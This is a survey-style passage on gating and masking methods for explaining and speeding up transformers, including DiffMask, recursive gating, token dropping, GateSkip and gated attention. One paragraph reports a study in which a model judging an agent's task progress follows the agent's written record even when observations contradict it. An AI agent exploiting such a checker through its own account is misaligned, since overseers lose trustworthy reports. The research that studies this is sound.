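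Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *VISION DIFFMASK*, adapted DiffMask to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. Wilker Aziz worked on both methods. To test the new method, the team trained a model to count the red patches in a grid of nine. A correct explanation should keep either all the red patches or all the others, since either set is enough to determine the count. Of the four methods compared, only VISION DIFFMASK did this consistently.

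The results on photographs were mixed. The researchers removed patches step by step and measured how much the output changed. When they removed the least important patches first, a smaller change was better, and the output changed by 17.4 with their method and 26.1 with the next best. When they removed the most important patches first, their method came third of four. Nalmpantis and colleagues explain that their scores fall into two groups, relevant and irrelevant, with no ranking within either group. DiffMask may be more reliable for finding which parts of the input a model doesn't need than for finding which matter most.

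A mask might also work only because of a peculiarity of one model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests this by fitting masks on one vision model and applying them to another. Masks that kept 10% of the pixels preserved 53.6% of the probability of the correct class on the second model, compared with 58.8% on the first. In the opposite direction, the figures were 60.3% and 67.7%, but a random map reached 51.6%, so much of the preserved probability did not depend on choosing the right pixels.

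Researchers could run the same test on two BERTs fine-tuned with different seeds. If the masks transferred well, they would be unlikely to rely on quirks of one network. This would not prove that they are faithful, because a mask that correctly identifies a shortcut used by only one model should fail on the other.

A related difficulty with masking hidden states is that the result can depend on the layer where masking starts. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studies a 32-layer model used to decide whether an AI agent has finished a step of its task. The model's decisions tend to follow the agent's written record even when observations contradict it. Deleting the record's tokens from layer 12 onwards made the model less likely to move on too early in a simulated household, but deleting them from layer 20 onwards had no measurable effect.

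By layer 20, the record's influence had probably spread to other tokens, so its own hidden states were no longer needed. A hidden-state mask at that depth would mark them as dispensable, even though the record had shaped the decision. The paper warns that deleting tokens halfway through also disrupts the computation, so the experiment does not prove that the record had overwritten the observations. For BERT, one could trace the transfer by replacing a word's hidden state at higher and higher layers and checking which other positions' hidden states stop changing in response.

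## Recursive gating and re-reading in reading comprehension models

DiffMask explains a trained model by running it a second time with some words removed. A model can also learn to explain its answers while it learns the task. Recursive dynamic gating does this for exam questions about a passage, highlighting the words that support its answer. People rated these highlights far above ones based on attention weights. However, the model chooses the answer in one pass and produces the highlights in another, so a good rating doesn't show that the highlighted words led to the answer. A related design, dynamic re-reading, selects one word at a time, but its classifier also receives a summary of the full text.

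### A teacher and a student with the same weights

*Unsupervised Explanation Generation for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addresses multiple-choice questions such as "where can we find water?", each with a passage and up to four possible answers. The right answer often rewords something in the passage, so readers may want to see which part supports it. The model is ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose 12 layers share the same weights. It takes the passage, the question and one option together as input and scores the option. A softmax then turns the options' scores into probabilities.

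Cui and colleagues run ALBERT twice on every input. The teacher pass uses the full input, while the student pass uses gates to shrink the hidden states of the passage words before each layer. Both passes share the same weights and are trained together. The teacher pass produces the final answer, and the student's gates provide the explanation. If the student can answer nearly as well as the teacher with less of the passage, its gates have presumably kept the relevant part.

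The gates for layer i come from the hidden states H of the layer below:

1. An extra transformer layer with its own weights reads these hidden states and reduces each token to one number, r.
2. A convolution computes a weighted sum of each token's number and its neighbours' numbers, and the model adds the result to r. The window is three tokens wide for English and five for Chinese.
3. An activation function called GELU brings negative values close to 0, and the model clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
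4. The model mixes this new value with a history term.
5. It sets the gates for the question and the option to 1, so only the passage can fade.

As formulas, with g for the final gates and ĝ for the new values:

ĝ_i = clip(GELU(r_i + conv(r_i)))

g_i = γⁱ · history + (1 − γⁱ) · ĝ_i

H_i = Layer(g_i · H_(i−1))

The history term keeps gates from closing abruptly. It is either the previous layer's gate ("recursive history") or 1 ("constant history"). The decay γ is below 1, so γⁱ shrinks with depth and the new values have more weight in higher layers.

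Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the cross-entropy on the right option, averaged over teacher and student. The second is the squared difference between their scores, after dividing both by 8. The third is the cosine similarity between the student's final gates and a list of ones, which penalises the student for leaving every gate open.

### Gains in accuracy without selection

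Cui and colleagues tested the method on RACE, which contains English exam questions for Chinese school students; DREAM, which uses dialogues; and C3, which is in Chinese. The table shows the teacher's average test accuracy over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | ALBERT alone | Constant history | Recursive history |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 69.1 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| DREAM | 66.1 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| C3 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

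Recursive history did best on RACE, which has about 88,000 training questions, and constant history did best on the two smaller datasets. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model needs more data to learn a recursive history.

The gains are modest but appear on all three datasets. On RACE, nearly all of the 1.2-point gain over ordinary ALBERT came from something other than learning to find the relevant words. Without the cosine penalty, most gates stayed at 1 and the student read nearly everything, yet the teacher's accuracy fell only from 70.3 to 70.2. Cui and colleagues think that training the student regularises the teacher. They may be right, but the regularisation evidently doesn't require a student that selects words.

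Removing other parts lowered the teacher's accuracy slightly more, to 70.0 without smoothing, 69.8 without the history term and 69.7 without the loss that pulls the two passes' scores together. That last loss has a much larger effect on the student, whose test accuracy was 66.8 with it and 60.3 without it.

### Human ratings of the highlights

For the human evaluation, Cui and colleagues randomly chose 100 RACE test questions that the model had answered correctly. They showed annotators the ten passage words with the highest final gates, along with two words on either side of each. They did the same with attention weights, averaged over heads and positions. The annotators rated each explanation from 1 (wrong or unreadable) to 5 (sufficient, with very little redundant text). Explanations from the gates averaged 4.14, and those from attention averaged 2.26. The annotators gave a 4 or 5 to 80%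 of the gate explanations and 18% of the attention explanations.

For the question "where can we find water?", the gates highlighted "water is found almost everywhere". Attention picked out several fragments, including one about water being needed everywhere, which is a different point. The gates could also highlight supporting text that shared little wording with the answer. For the option that African American women "use the internet more than men", they highlighted a sentence with the percentages of women (60 percent) and men (50 percent) who are online.

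The difference is large, but averaged attention is a weak baseline because it nearly always gave the most weight to words at the beginning and end of the passage, close to the special markers. The smoothing step also gives neighbouring words similar gates, so the top ten words tend to lie close together and form readable phrases, which may be partly why annotators preferred the gates.

A harder comparison would be with the sentence that shares the most words with the question and the predicted answer. *ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this way of choosing evidence on exam questions similar to those in RACE, using BERT-base to predict the answers. The chosen sentences scored an F1 of 41.8 against human-marked evidence. A model trained to predict evidence scored 43.5, and people scored 90.5 against each other. The tests did not include recursive gating, so its 4.14 can't be compared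 with these scores. *PALRACE* (2021) provides human-marked evidence for passages from the RACE test set itself, which would allow a direct comparison.

Highlighting also suits some questions better than others. *RACE* (2017), which introduced the dataset, describes questions about a passage's main idea or the writer's attitude. A few highlighted phrases can rarely support an answer to such questions. The annotators for *ExpMRC* skipped questions asking for the best title or the main idea.

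All these comparisons measure plausibility, and Cui and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers shows why that isn't enough. They took 100 questions that the model had got wrong and looked at the gates for the correct option. In 56% of cases, the highlights gave reasonable support for that option, compared with 18% for attention. Cui and colleagues see this as a strength, since the gates are closely related to the truth. But it also means that the gates can highlight good evidence for an answer the model did not give. ALBERT computes a separate set of gates for each option, and each set may mark the text most closely related to its option. Explaining a wrong answer would at least require comparing the gates for the rejected option with those for the chosen one.

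### Whether the gates explain the teacher's answer

The student's best test accuracy on RACE was 66.8%, and the teacher's was 71.4%. If both scores come from the same run, the teacher was right and the student wrong on at least 4.6% of all questions, or about one in 16 of the teacher's correct answers. The true share is probably higher, because the student must also have been right on some questions that the teacher missed. The highlights for the questions that only the teacher got right come from a computation that reached a different answer. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the answer in different ways.

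The student's accuracy is also weak evidence that its gates kept the right text, because many of the questions can be answered without the passage. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained a model on only the questions and options of RACE++, an extended version of RACE. It scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% for a model that also read the passage and 25% for guessing. For example, if a question asks for the name of Mina's sister, a reader can rule out "David" without the passage. Their model was larger than Cui and colleagues' ALBERT, which would probably do worse without the passage. Still, the passage may account for only a small part of the student's 66.8. One could test this by training a student with every passage gate set to 0.

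The history term makes it harder to claim that the student narrows its reading layer by layer. With constant history and γ = 0.8, a passage word whose new value is 0 at layer 1 still gets a gate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The table shows the lowest gate each formula allows, using the decay rates Cui and colleagues chose and assuming the recursive history starts at 1.

| Layer | Constant history, γ = 0.8 | Recursive history, γ = 0.9 |
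|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

Some of the growth in selectivity therefore comes from the design, since the early gates have to stay open whatever the student learns. Before any gate can close, attention has several layers to copy information from the passage to the question and the option, whose gates never close.

This affects the explanations because the highlights use only the final gates. In the RACE model, 72% of a final gate comes from the value computed at layer 12 and 19% from layer 11. A low final gate means that the last layer received little of that word's hidden state, but the student may still have used the word in earlier layers.

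The cosine penalty has its own quirk. Cosine similarity measures the direction of a list of numbers and ignores its length. For the passage alone, gates of 0.1 on every word would thus cost as much as gates of 1. The gates on the question and the option change this somewhat, because they stay at 1. For a passage of 300 tokens with 20 tokens of question and option, the penalty works out as follows:

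| Gates on the 300 passage tokens | Cosine penalty |
|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1.00 |
| All at 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 30 at 1 and the rest at 0 | 0.40 |
| All at 0 | 0.25 |

The penalty encourages selection because it is lower when the student keeps 30 tokens and drops the rest than when it scales all of them down equally. But the student can also reduce the penalty substantially by scaling down the whole passage, without selecting among the tokens.

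Dimming may not remove much information either, because its effect depends on what attention adds afterwards. Suppose a gate of 0.1 shrinks a word's vector to a tenth of its length, and attention then adds a vector half as long as the original. The word's own vector now makes up a sixth of the combined length instead of two thirds. Layer normalisation restores the overall scale but not these proportions, so much of the word's information is lost. But if the word attends mainly to other dimmed words, the added vector shrinks by about the same factor, the proportions stay about the same, and normalisation undoes most of the gate's effect.

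A fairer test of the explanations would give the teacher only the highlighted phrases and count how often its answer stays the same, then remove those phrases and count how often the answer changes. Random phrases of the same length would provide a baseline.

### Re-reading one word at a time

The analogy with human reading has some empirical support. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, tracked people's eyes as they read RACE passages with a question in mind. A word's relevance to the question affected how often people went back to it more than how long they looked at it the first time. In BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same task, attention weights in lower layers mostly reflected basic features of the text, while those in deeper layers were also sensitive to the question.

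This makes it reasonable to let gates close late, as Cui and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that transformers read as people do. A regression on the attention weights of pretrained models predicted human reading times with a correlation of about 0.5, but models with random weights already reached about 0.3.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *LadRa-Net*, built re-reading into their models explicitly. The models compare two sentences, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. An earlier version, DRr-Net, doesn't use BERT. It encodes both sentences with a recurrent network and then re-reads each in six steps. At each step, it gives every word a score m that depends on the word, the picks so far and a summary of the other sentence. The words' weights are

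weight of word i = exp(β · m_i) / sum over all words j of exp(β · m_j)

where β is a large number. If two words score 1.0 and 0.9, β = 1 gives them weights of 52% and 48%, while β = 100 gives the higher-scoring word more than 99.99%. The model thus picks almost exactly one word, and gradient descent can still train it. The drawback is that a tiny difference in score, perhaps due to the random seed, can decide which word appears in the explanation. A second recurrent network takes in the picked word's vector and updates its state before the next step.

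LadRa-Net replaces the first recurrent network with BERT-base and uses a weighted sum of BERT's layers. It also computes vectors for phrases of two and three tokens. At each of five steps, it picks a token and then phrases to go with it. A coverage term discourages it from returning to the same place too often.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of LadRa-Net to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy on SNLI and SciTail, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is the best of five runs.

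| Model | SNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| BERT with phrases | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| BERT with re-reading | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| Full LadRa-Net | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| LadRa-Net without the summary vector in the final step | 85.6 | 82.7 |

Re-reading alone barely changed accuracy on SNLI and slightly lowered it on SciTail. Adding re-reading to phrases raised accuracy by 0.4 and 0.6 points. Differences this small between the best of five runs could be due to chance.

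The last row matters most for the explanations. LadRa-Net averages the states from its re-reading steps with a vector that summarises both sentences, then classifies the result. Without that vector, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on SNLI and 11.2 on SciTail. The picks therefore can't fully explain the decision, because the classifier also depends heavily on the summary vector.

Zhang and colleagues list the sequences of picks only for DRr-Net. Given the sentences "a person in a red shirt and black pants hunched over" and "a person wears a red shirt", DRr-Net alternated between "red" and "shirt" in both and correctly predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. A word's vector is the same at every step, so returning to it adds no new information. Although the sequence looks like someone checking a detail, the repetition may only mean that the same words kept the highest scores.

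The sequences may be more useful for studying errors. DRr-Net failed to recognise that "the man is in a black shirt" follows from "the man in the black t-shirt is trying to throw something". Its last two picks from the longer sentence were both "throw", and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra information misled it. One could test this by preventing the model from picking "throw" and checking whether its answer changes.

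### Newer models that explain themselves

One way to tie an explanation to an answer is to give a predictor only the words that a generator selects, as in L2X. Unlike recursive gating, this guarantees that the omitted words cannot directly influence the predictor.

Yet the selected words may still not be real evidence. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little real information about sentiment. The predictor had learned accidental patterns and generalised poorly to new reviews. Accuracy on new text is therefore a better check, but it is not conclusive, because a generator can encode the answer in its choice of words, as L2X did with single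 pixels, and the code would also work on new reviews. Liu and colleagues counter this by training an attacker to find excerpts that make the predictor answer wrongly, and then teaching the predictor to treat those excerpts as uninformative.

In such models, BERT can be worse at selecting words than much smaller networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the words models selected in beer reviews with those people had marked. For comments on aroma, a basic generator and predictor scored an F1 of 41.8 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's last layer, where the hidden states of different words become so similar that a generator can barely distinguish them. If they are right, the top of the network is a poor place to choose words, yet recursive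 gating computes most of its final gates there.

Their own method splits BERT-base in two. The first seven layers select words, discarding some in two steps, and the other five classify the text from the words that remain. Its F1 for aroma was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method on BERT. Yuan and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful because the upper layers use only the selected words. But by the time the lower layers discard a word, attention may already have copied its information to words that remain. The F1 scores measure agreement with people, so they can't be used to detect this.

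In *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), a BERT-base teacher passes its selections to two smaller BERTs. Unlike the student in recursive gating, each of these students answers from its own selection. *MIL-BERT* (2026) derives performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which choose the same words again when given only the words they selected. This property is worth checking in other models too, because if a selector changes its choice once the other words are gone, the original choice depended on words that the explanation leaves out.

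Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, instead let the classifier read the full text. The same model also produces a soft mask for each class. During training, it classifies each text two more times, once with only the words the mask selects and once with only the rest. The loss rewards masks when the model predicts the correct label from the selected words and gives that label a low probability without them. These extra passes train the masks but do not train the model to classify incomplete texts better.

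Unlike Cui and colleagues, Brinner and Zarrieß tested the explanations on the model that gives the answers. They removed between 5% and 95% of the words in each film review, starting with the most important. A larger drop in the probability of the correct class is better on this test, and the average drop was 0.851 with their method, compared with 0.484 for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier and 0.210 for a generator and predictor. Their method did worse than integrated gradients when they kept only the most important words in scientific abstracts. A smaller drop is better on that test, and the probability fell by 0.088 with their method, compared with 0.030 for integrated gradients.

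These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than ratings do, but they favour the new method because its training rewards nearly the same thing. Brinner and Zarrieß make the same criticism of a rival method that also scored well. The masks are also trained to support the correct label, which may differ from the model's answer. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) applies an earlier masking method by Brinner and Zarrieß to decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. It avoids that problem by searching for words that support the label the model predicted. Legal experts disagreed with the resulting explanations, but that could be because the masks were wrong or because the model relied on poor evidence.

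Removing words also creates texts unlike those the classifier learned from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns to restore text in which a special token has replaced some words. Missing words are therefore familiar to the model, which makes the effect of removing one easier to interpret, though redundant words can still hide each other's influence. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

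*Learning to Explain* (2026) favors agreement with people over removal tests, citing unfamiliar inputs, redundancy and the lack of a known right answer. It therefore trains a network to turn attention patterns into the highlights that people would choose. The objections to removal tests are sound, but agreement with people can't establish faithfulness, as De Cao and colleagues pointed out.

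## Gates that let tokens skip layers

Some gates exist only to save computing time, by letting a transformer drop tokens partway through or skip layers for tokens that need little processing. If training penalizes open gates, it should keep them open mainly where the computation helps, so the learned gates may show where a model needs its layers. But the model's weights usually train along with the gates, so most of them show this only for a model that has adapted to skipping.

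### Dropping tokens by the attention they receive

BERT classifies a text from the last hidden state of CLS, yet it carries every token through all 12 layers. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) tried reading the prediction from other positions. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell from 92.43% by an average of only 1.2%. They found that the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth. They attribute this to attention, which spreads the same information across the sentence and makes many of the vectors redundant.

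PoWER-BERT removes vectors layer by layer. It ranks the tokens at each layer by the total attention they receive:

Sig(w) = sum over heads h and tokens w′ of A_h(w′, w)

where A_h(w′, w) is the weight that head h gives to w when it updates w′. To learn how many tokens to keep, training temporarily adds a soft gate for each rank, so r_j(k) multiplies whichever token ranks kth at layer j. It minimises

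task loss + λ · sum over layers j of j · (r_j(1) + r_j(2) + … + r_j(N))

If a layer's gates add up to 72.4, the final model keeps the top 73 tokens there for every text, and it trains once more with the others removed. The factor j makes the penalty for an open gate 12 times as large at layer 12 as at layer 1. The model would therefore tend to keep fewer tokens in higher layers even if a token were equally useful at every layer.

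On a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the model cut the total number of vectors per text from 3,072 to 868, keeping 153 at the first layer and 5 at the last. Across 11 datasets, it ran 2.0 to 4.5 times as fast as BERT and scored at most one point lower.

Many of the vectors PoWER-BERT dropped were probably padding, the blank tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. A later comparison counted arithmetic operations for one text at a time, which needs no padding. In that comparison, PoWER-BERT's speedup was 1.18 instead of 2.4 on sentiment, and 1.07 instead of 2.7 on news paraphrases.

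The ranking does carry some information. On sentences of more than 16 tokens, keeping the most attended tokens gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for keeping the same number of random positions. In two examples from Goyal and colleagues, stop words and punctuation disappeared at the first layer and more relevant words disappeared at later layers, but the prediction stayed correct. As with masks on hidden states, a token the model can drop at one depth may still have mattered earlier.

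### Predicting each token's contribution

Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022), in *AdapLeR*, let the number of remaining tokens vary from text to text. They also replace attention with saliency, which measures how strongly the score y for a class responds to a token's input vector h:

S = length of (∂y/∂h ⊙ h)

Computing gradients for every new text would cancel out the savings, so a small network at each layer, the contribution predictor, estimates the saliency from the hidden states. The method works as follows:

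1. Fine-tune BERT on the task and record each token's saliency, averaged over the three best versions saved during training.
2. Start again from pretrained BERT and train it on the task together with the predictors, which learn to match the recorded scores. The predicted scores for a text sum to 1.
3. At each layer, drop every token whose score is below η/n, where n is the number of tokens and η is a learned number between 0 and 1. CLS always stays.

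With 20 tokens and η = 0.5, for example, a token needs a score of at least 0.025, half an equal share.

During training, tokens fade out gradually. The model adds a negative number m to a token's attention score before the softmax, which multiplies the token's weight relative to other tokens by eᵐ. At m = −5, less than 1% of that relative weight remains. Zero vectors, by contrast, still receive attention.

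A separate loss on the number of remaining tokens adjusts only the thresholds and the share given to CLS. Modarressi and colleagues do not train the predictors on this loss because it could lower tokens' scores simply to reduce computing time. Leaving the predictors out makes the scores more useful as explanations.

The table gives accuracy, with the speedup over BERT in brackets.

| Task | BERT | PoWER-BERT | AdapLeR |
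|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.3 | 98.1 (14.80×) | 98.9 (22.23×) |
| News topics | 94.4 | 92.1 (12.50×) | 92.5 (17.10×) |
| Hate speech | 68.3 | 66.9 (2.69×) | 68.6 (4.73×) |
| Long film reviews | 93.8 | 92.2 (1.70×) | 91.7 (3.21×) |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 92.7 | 92.1 (1.18×) | 92.3 (1.49×) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.2 | 82.9 (1.10×) | 82.9 (1.42×) |

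The differences between tasks make sense, because one word, such as "soccer", can reveal the topic of a news story, whereas comparing two sentences requires more of the text. Modarressi and colleagues report the largest speedup among methods that drop tokens on all eight of their datasets. DistilBERT, a smaller BERT that applies the same computation to every text, was faster on four of them.

They also compared the predictors with words that people had marked as evidence in film reviews. A word counted as selected if its score exceeded an equal share of the total. The predictors generally selected fewer unmarked words than saliency or attention did, but selecting fewer words lowers this error rate whichever words they are. Average precision, which measures how well the words are ranked without using a threshold, was consistently higher for plain saliency than for the predictors. The predictors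 therefore seem to reproduce the scores they learned from imperfectly, at least as measured by agreement with people.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about attention as a measure of importance. They fine-tuned BERT on only some of the words in each film review, the same number that people had marked as evidence for the review's label. Accuracy was 92.3% with the most salient words and 78.5% with the most attended ones. The marked words gave 96.7%, more than the 93.3% for full reviews, but choosing words as evidence for a label may itself have revealed the label.

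### GateSkip's gates and budget

Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, keep every token but let some of them skip blocks. Their method, GateSkip, puts a gate on the output of each attention and feed-forward block in a pretrained language model:

h_next = h + g ⊙ Block(h), with g = sigmoid(W·h + b)

The gate g has one value per dimension and depends on the token's current hidden state h. W starts near zero and b starts at 5, so every gate begins near sigmoid(5) = 0.993 and the model behaves almost as it did without gates. Training updates the gates and all of the model's weights to minimise the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times a penalty on gate size.

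GateSkip decides which tokens skip a block by averaging each token's gate values into one score and ranking the tokens by score. With ten tokens and a budget of 80%, the two lowest-ranked tokens skip the block and keep their hidden states unchanged. The budget falls from 100% to 80% during training so that the model adapts to skipped tokens. The same budget applies at every layer, so the number of skips can't be used to compare how much each layer matters.

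Laitenberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics and common-sense questions that require written-out reasoning. The scores are average accuracies.

| Model | Computation saved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without gates | 0% | 30.97 |
| GateSkip | 0% | 23.53 |
| GateSkip | 15% | 22.14 |
| Llama with random skipping | 15% | 1.67 |

According to the paper's abstract, GateSkip cuts computation by up to 15% while keeping over 90% of baseline accuracy. For this model, that is true only if the baseline is GateSkip without skipping. With 15% less computation, the model keeps 94% of that baseline's score but only 71% of the original Llama's, so most of the loss occurs before any token skips a block.

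The comparison with random skipping suggests that the gates rank tokens usefully. Training with a falling budget could also explain part of the difference, because it prepares a model for tokens that skip layers. Shuffling the ranking inside the trained GateSkip model would separate the two effects.

### Reading the gate maps

The paper's appendix maps gate values for a word problem about a man selling horses. The start token and punctuation have high values at all layers, while deeper layers are more selective among the other tokens. Function words have lower values than content words, particularly in later layers. According to the introduction, however, the start token and punctuation are a priority of the early layers, and content words take over in deeper ones.

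Gate values differ very little between tokens. Across three datasets, the start token's average gate was about 0.01 higher than that of the next-highest token, and the gaps after that were below 0.001. In one attention layer, most gates clustered around 0.685, 0.692 and 0.702. Raising a gate from 0.69 to 0.70 increases the block's contribution by only about 1.5%. A dark and a light cell in the map can therefore represent nearly the same update, unless the lighter token ranks too low to fit the budget and skips the block.

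These maps also come from a version in which all attention blocks share one gate and all feed-forward blocks share another. With separate gates, the attention values were highest in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 9, where numbers stood out. The feed-forward values were high almost everywhere. Since the training data included mathematics problems, the emphasis on numbers may be specific to this model.

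Laitenberger and colleagues suggest using the gates to check whether a model refuses a request for the right reason. In a prompt asking how to build a chemical weapon, the gate values were highest for "chemical weapon" and "please". One prompt is too little evidence that the gates can be used this way, and the high value for "please" is hard to explain if they detect dangerous content. Replacing "chemical weapon" with "garden shed" would show whether the gates respond to the danger or to any object of the request.

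### How far the gates depend on trained weights

To see how much the rest of the model adapts, Laitenberger and colleagues also trained gates on a model that they had fine-tuned on the same data and then frozen. At full computation, it scored 14.9 on the reasoning questions, compared with 26.8 when they trained all the weights along with the gates. They conclude that the original hidden states may not contain enough information to decide which tokens can skip, so the model has to learn to store it.

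These scores don't fully support that conclusion, because no token skips anything at full computation. The gates must have lowered the frozen model's score by shrinking the blocks' outputs, which a frozen model can't compensate for. When 15% of the computation was saved, the frozen model kept 85% of its own full-computation score and the trainable one kept 87%, so the frozen model's gates may have ranked tokens about as well. On multiple-choice tests, the two models were level at 15% savings, but the frozen model was clearly worse at 30% (26.7 against 32.7).

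*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduces FlexiDepth, which leaves the original weights of Llama 3 8B unchanged and adds small trained adapters and routers that decide whether a token skips a layer. It skipped 8 of 32 layers without lowering benchmark scores. Repeated or fixed phrases used fewer layers, while calculations and uncertain words used more. These patterns are better evidence about the original Llama than GateSkip's maps are, although the adapters may do some of the skipped layers' work.

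The savings vary with the text. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) ran FlexiDepth on 1,000 responses to general instructions, where it executed 89.18% of layers, skipping only about 3.5 of the 32. Each token took 1.94% longer to generate than when every layer ran, because routing takes time.

The same study shows that fine-tuning a model can change gate decisions even when the gates are frozen. It trained the routers of another method, SkipGPT, to execute about 80% of a model's blocks, then froze the routers and trained small additions to the model's weights. The share of blocks executed rose from 80.75% to 97.44% because the routers' input hidden states had changed. A map of skipped blocks can therefore become outdated after a little fine-tuning.

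### Skipping the middle layers

*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) builds on findings from interpretability. Earlier studies removed or swapped layers in trained models and found that the middle ones mattered least. Others found that early layers combine the pieces of a word in the vector of its last token, and that late layers turn features into predictions of the next token. These findings suggested that easy tokens could go directly from the early layers to the late ones.

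In their design, each block in the first half of the model adds a non-negative number to a running total S for each token. The gate on the block's output is 1 − S, or 0 once S reaches 1, and the mirror-image block in the second half uses the same gate. Suppose a 12-layer model, with blocks numbered 0 to 11, produces these totals for one token:

| Block pair | Total S | Gate on both blocks |
|---|---|---|
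| 0 and 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 7 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | at least 1.1 | 0 |

The token skips blocks 4 to 7, and later tokens can't attend to it there. Since S can't fall, the skipped blocks always form a continuous stretch around the middle.

Lawson and Aitchison trained the gated model from scratch on about 10 billion tokens and compared it with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers. The gates stayed mostly open unless an added loss made them close more often. With that loss, the gated model predicted text no better than an ordinary model with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. The estimate assumed the gates would save as much computation as possible in practice.

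The result is compatible with the earlier findings about redundancy. A trained model may work without a middle layer because neighbouring layers can compensate, but a new model won't necessarily benefit from using that layer only for selected tokens. Lawson and Aitchison suggest that larger models, whose middle layers are more redundant, might still benefit.

A gate can also choose layers for a whole text instead of for each token. *LayerRoute* (2026) adds a router to each of the 24 layers of a frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, along with small trained adapters in the attention blocks. Each router takes the average of the hidden states entering its layer as input, then either runs the layer or passes the hidden states on unchanged. Because all the tokens share one decision, such gates can show which layers the model runs for a text, but not which tokens need them.

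### Attention sinks and heads that do nothing

GateSkip's gates have high values for the start token. In many language models, this token is an attention sink, which means it attracts a large share of attention without carrying relevant content. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that the high values cast doubt on this account, because a token with no useful content should have received low ones. But a gate on the start token controls what a block writes into that token's own vector, and the token may need those updates to become a sink. High values are therefore compatible with the usual account.

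BERT has attention sinks too. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found heads that put almost all their attention on SEP, full stops and commas, whose value vectors are close to zero. The head's output is therefore close to zero, and the residual connection carries the token forward nearly unchanged. They interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token.

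This complicates De Cao and colleagues' idea that SEP stores information, at least for these heads. It also shows a weakness in PoWER-BERT's ranking, since a token can receive a lot of attention because it contributes almost nothing.

To do nothing in this way, a head needs very large gaps between its attention scores. To put 99.9% of its attention on one of 128 tokens, it has to score that token about 11.8 higher than all the others. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the need for such gaps causes very large activations elsewhere in the network, which make it hard to store the model's numbers in fewer bits.

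They therefore gave each head a sigmoid gate, computed from part of the current token's vector, and pretrained BERT-base from scratch. The largest activation fell from an average of 735 to 39. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, changed little, from 4.49 to 4.45. With 8-bit rounding, perplexity was 4.65 with gates and 1,294 without.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the idea on much larger models, with up to 15 billion parameters. Their best gate multiplies each head's output before the model merges the heads:

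Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(X·W)

Here Y is the head's output for the current token and X is that token's hidden state. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% in the ungated model to 4.8%. Other versions of the gate show which of its features matter.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each dimension of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
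| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before attention | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head can close its own gate for the current token. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, because it depends on the tokens the head attends to, not the token the head is updating. Every version improved perplexity, including the one that left the sink almost intact, so removing the sink can't explain all of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the extra nonlinear step between two linear operations.

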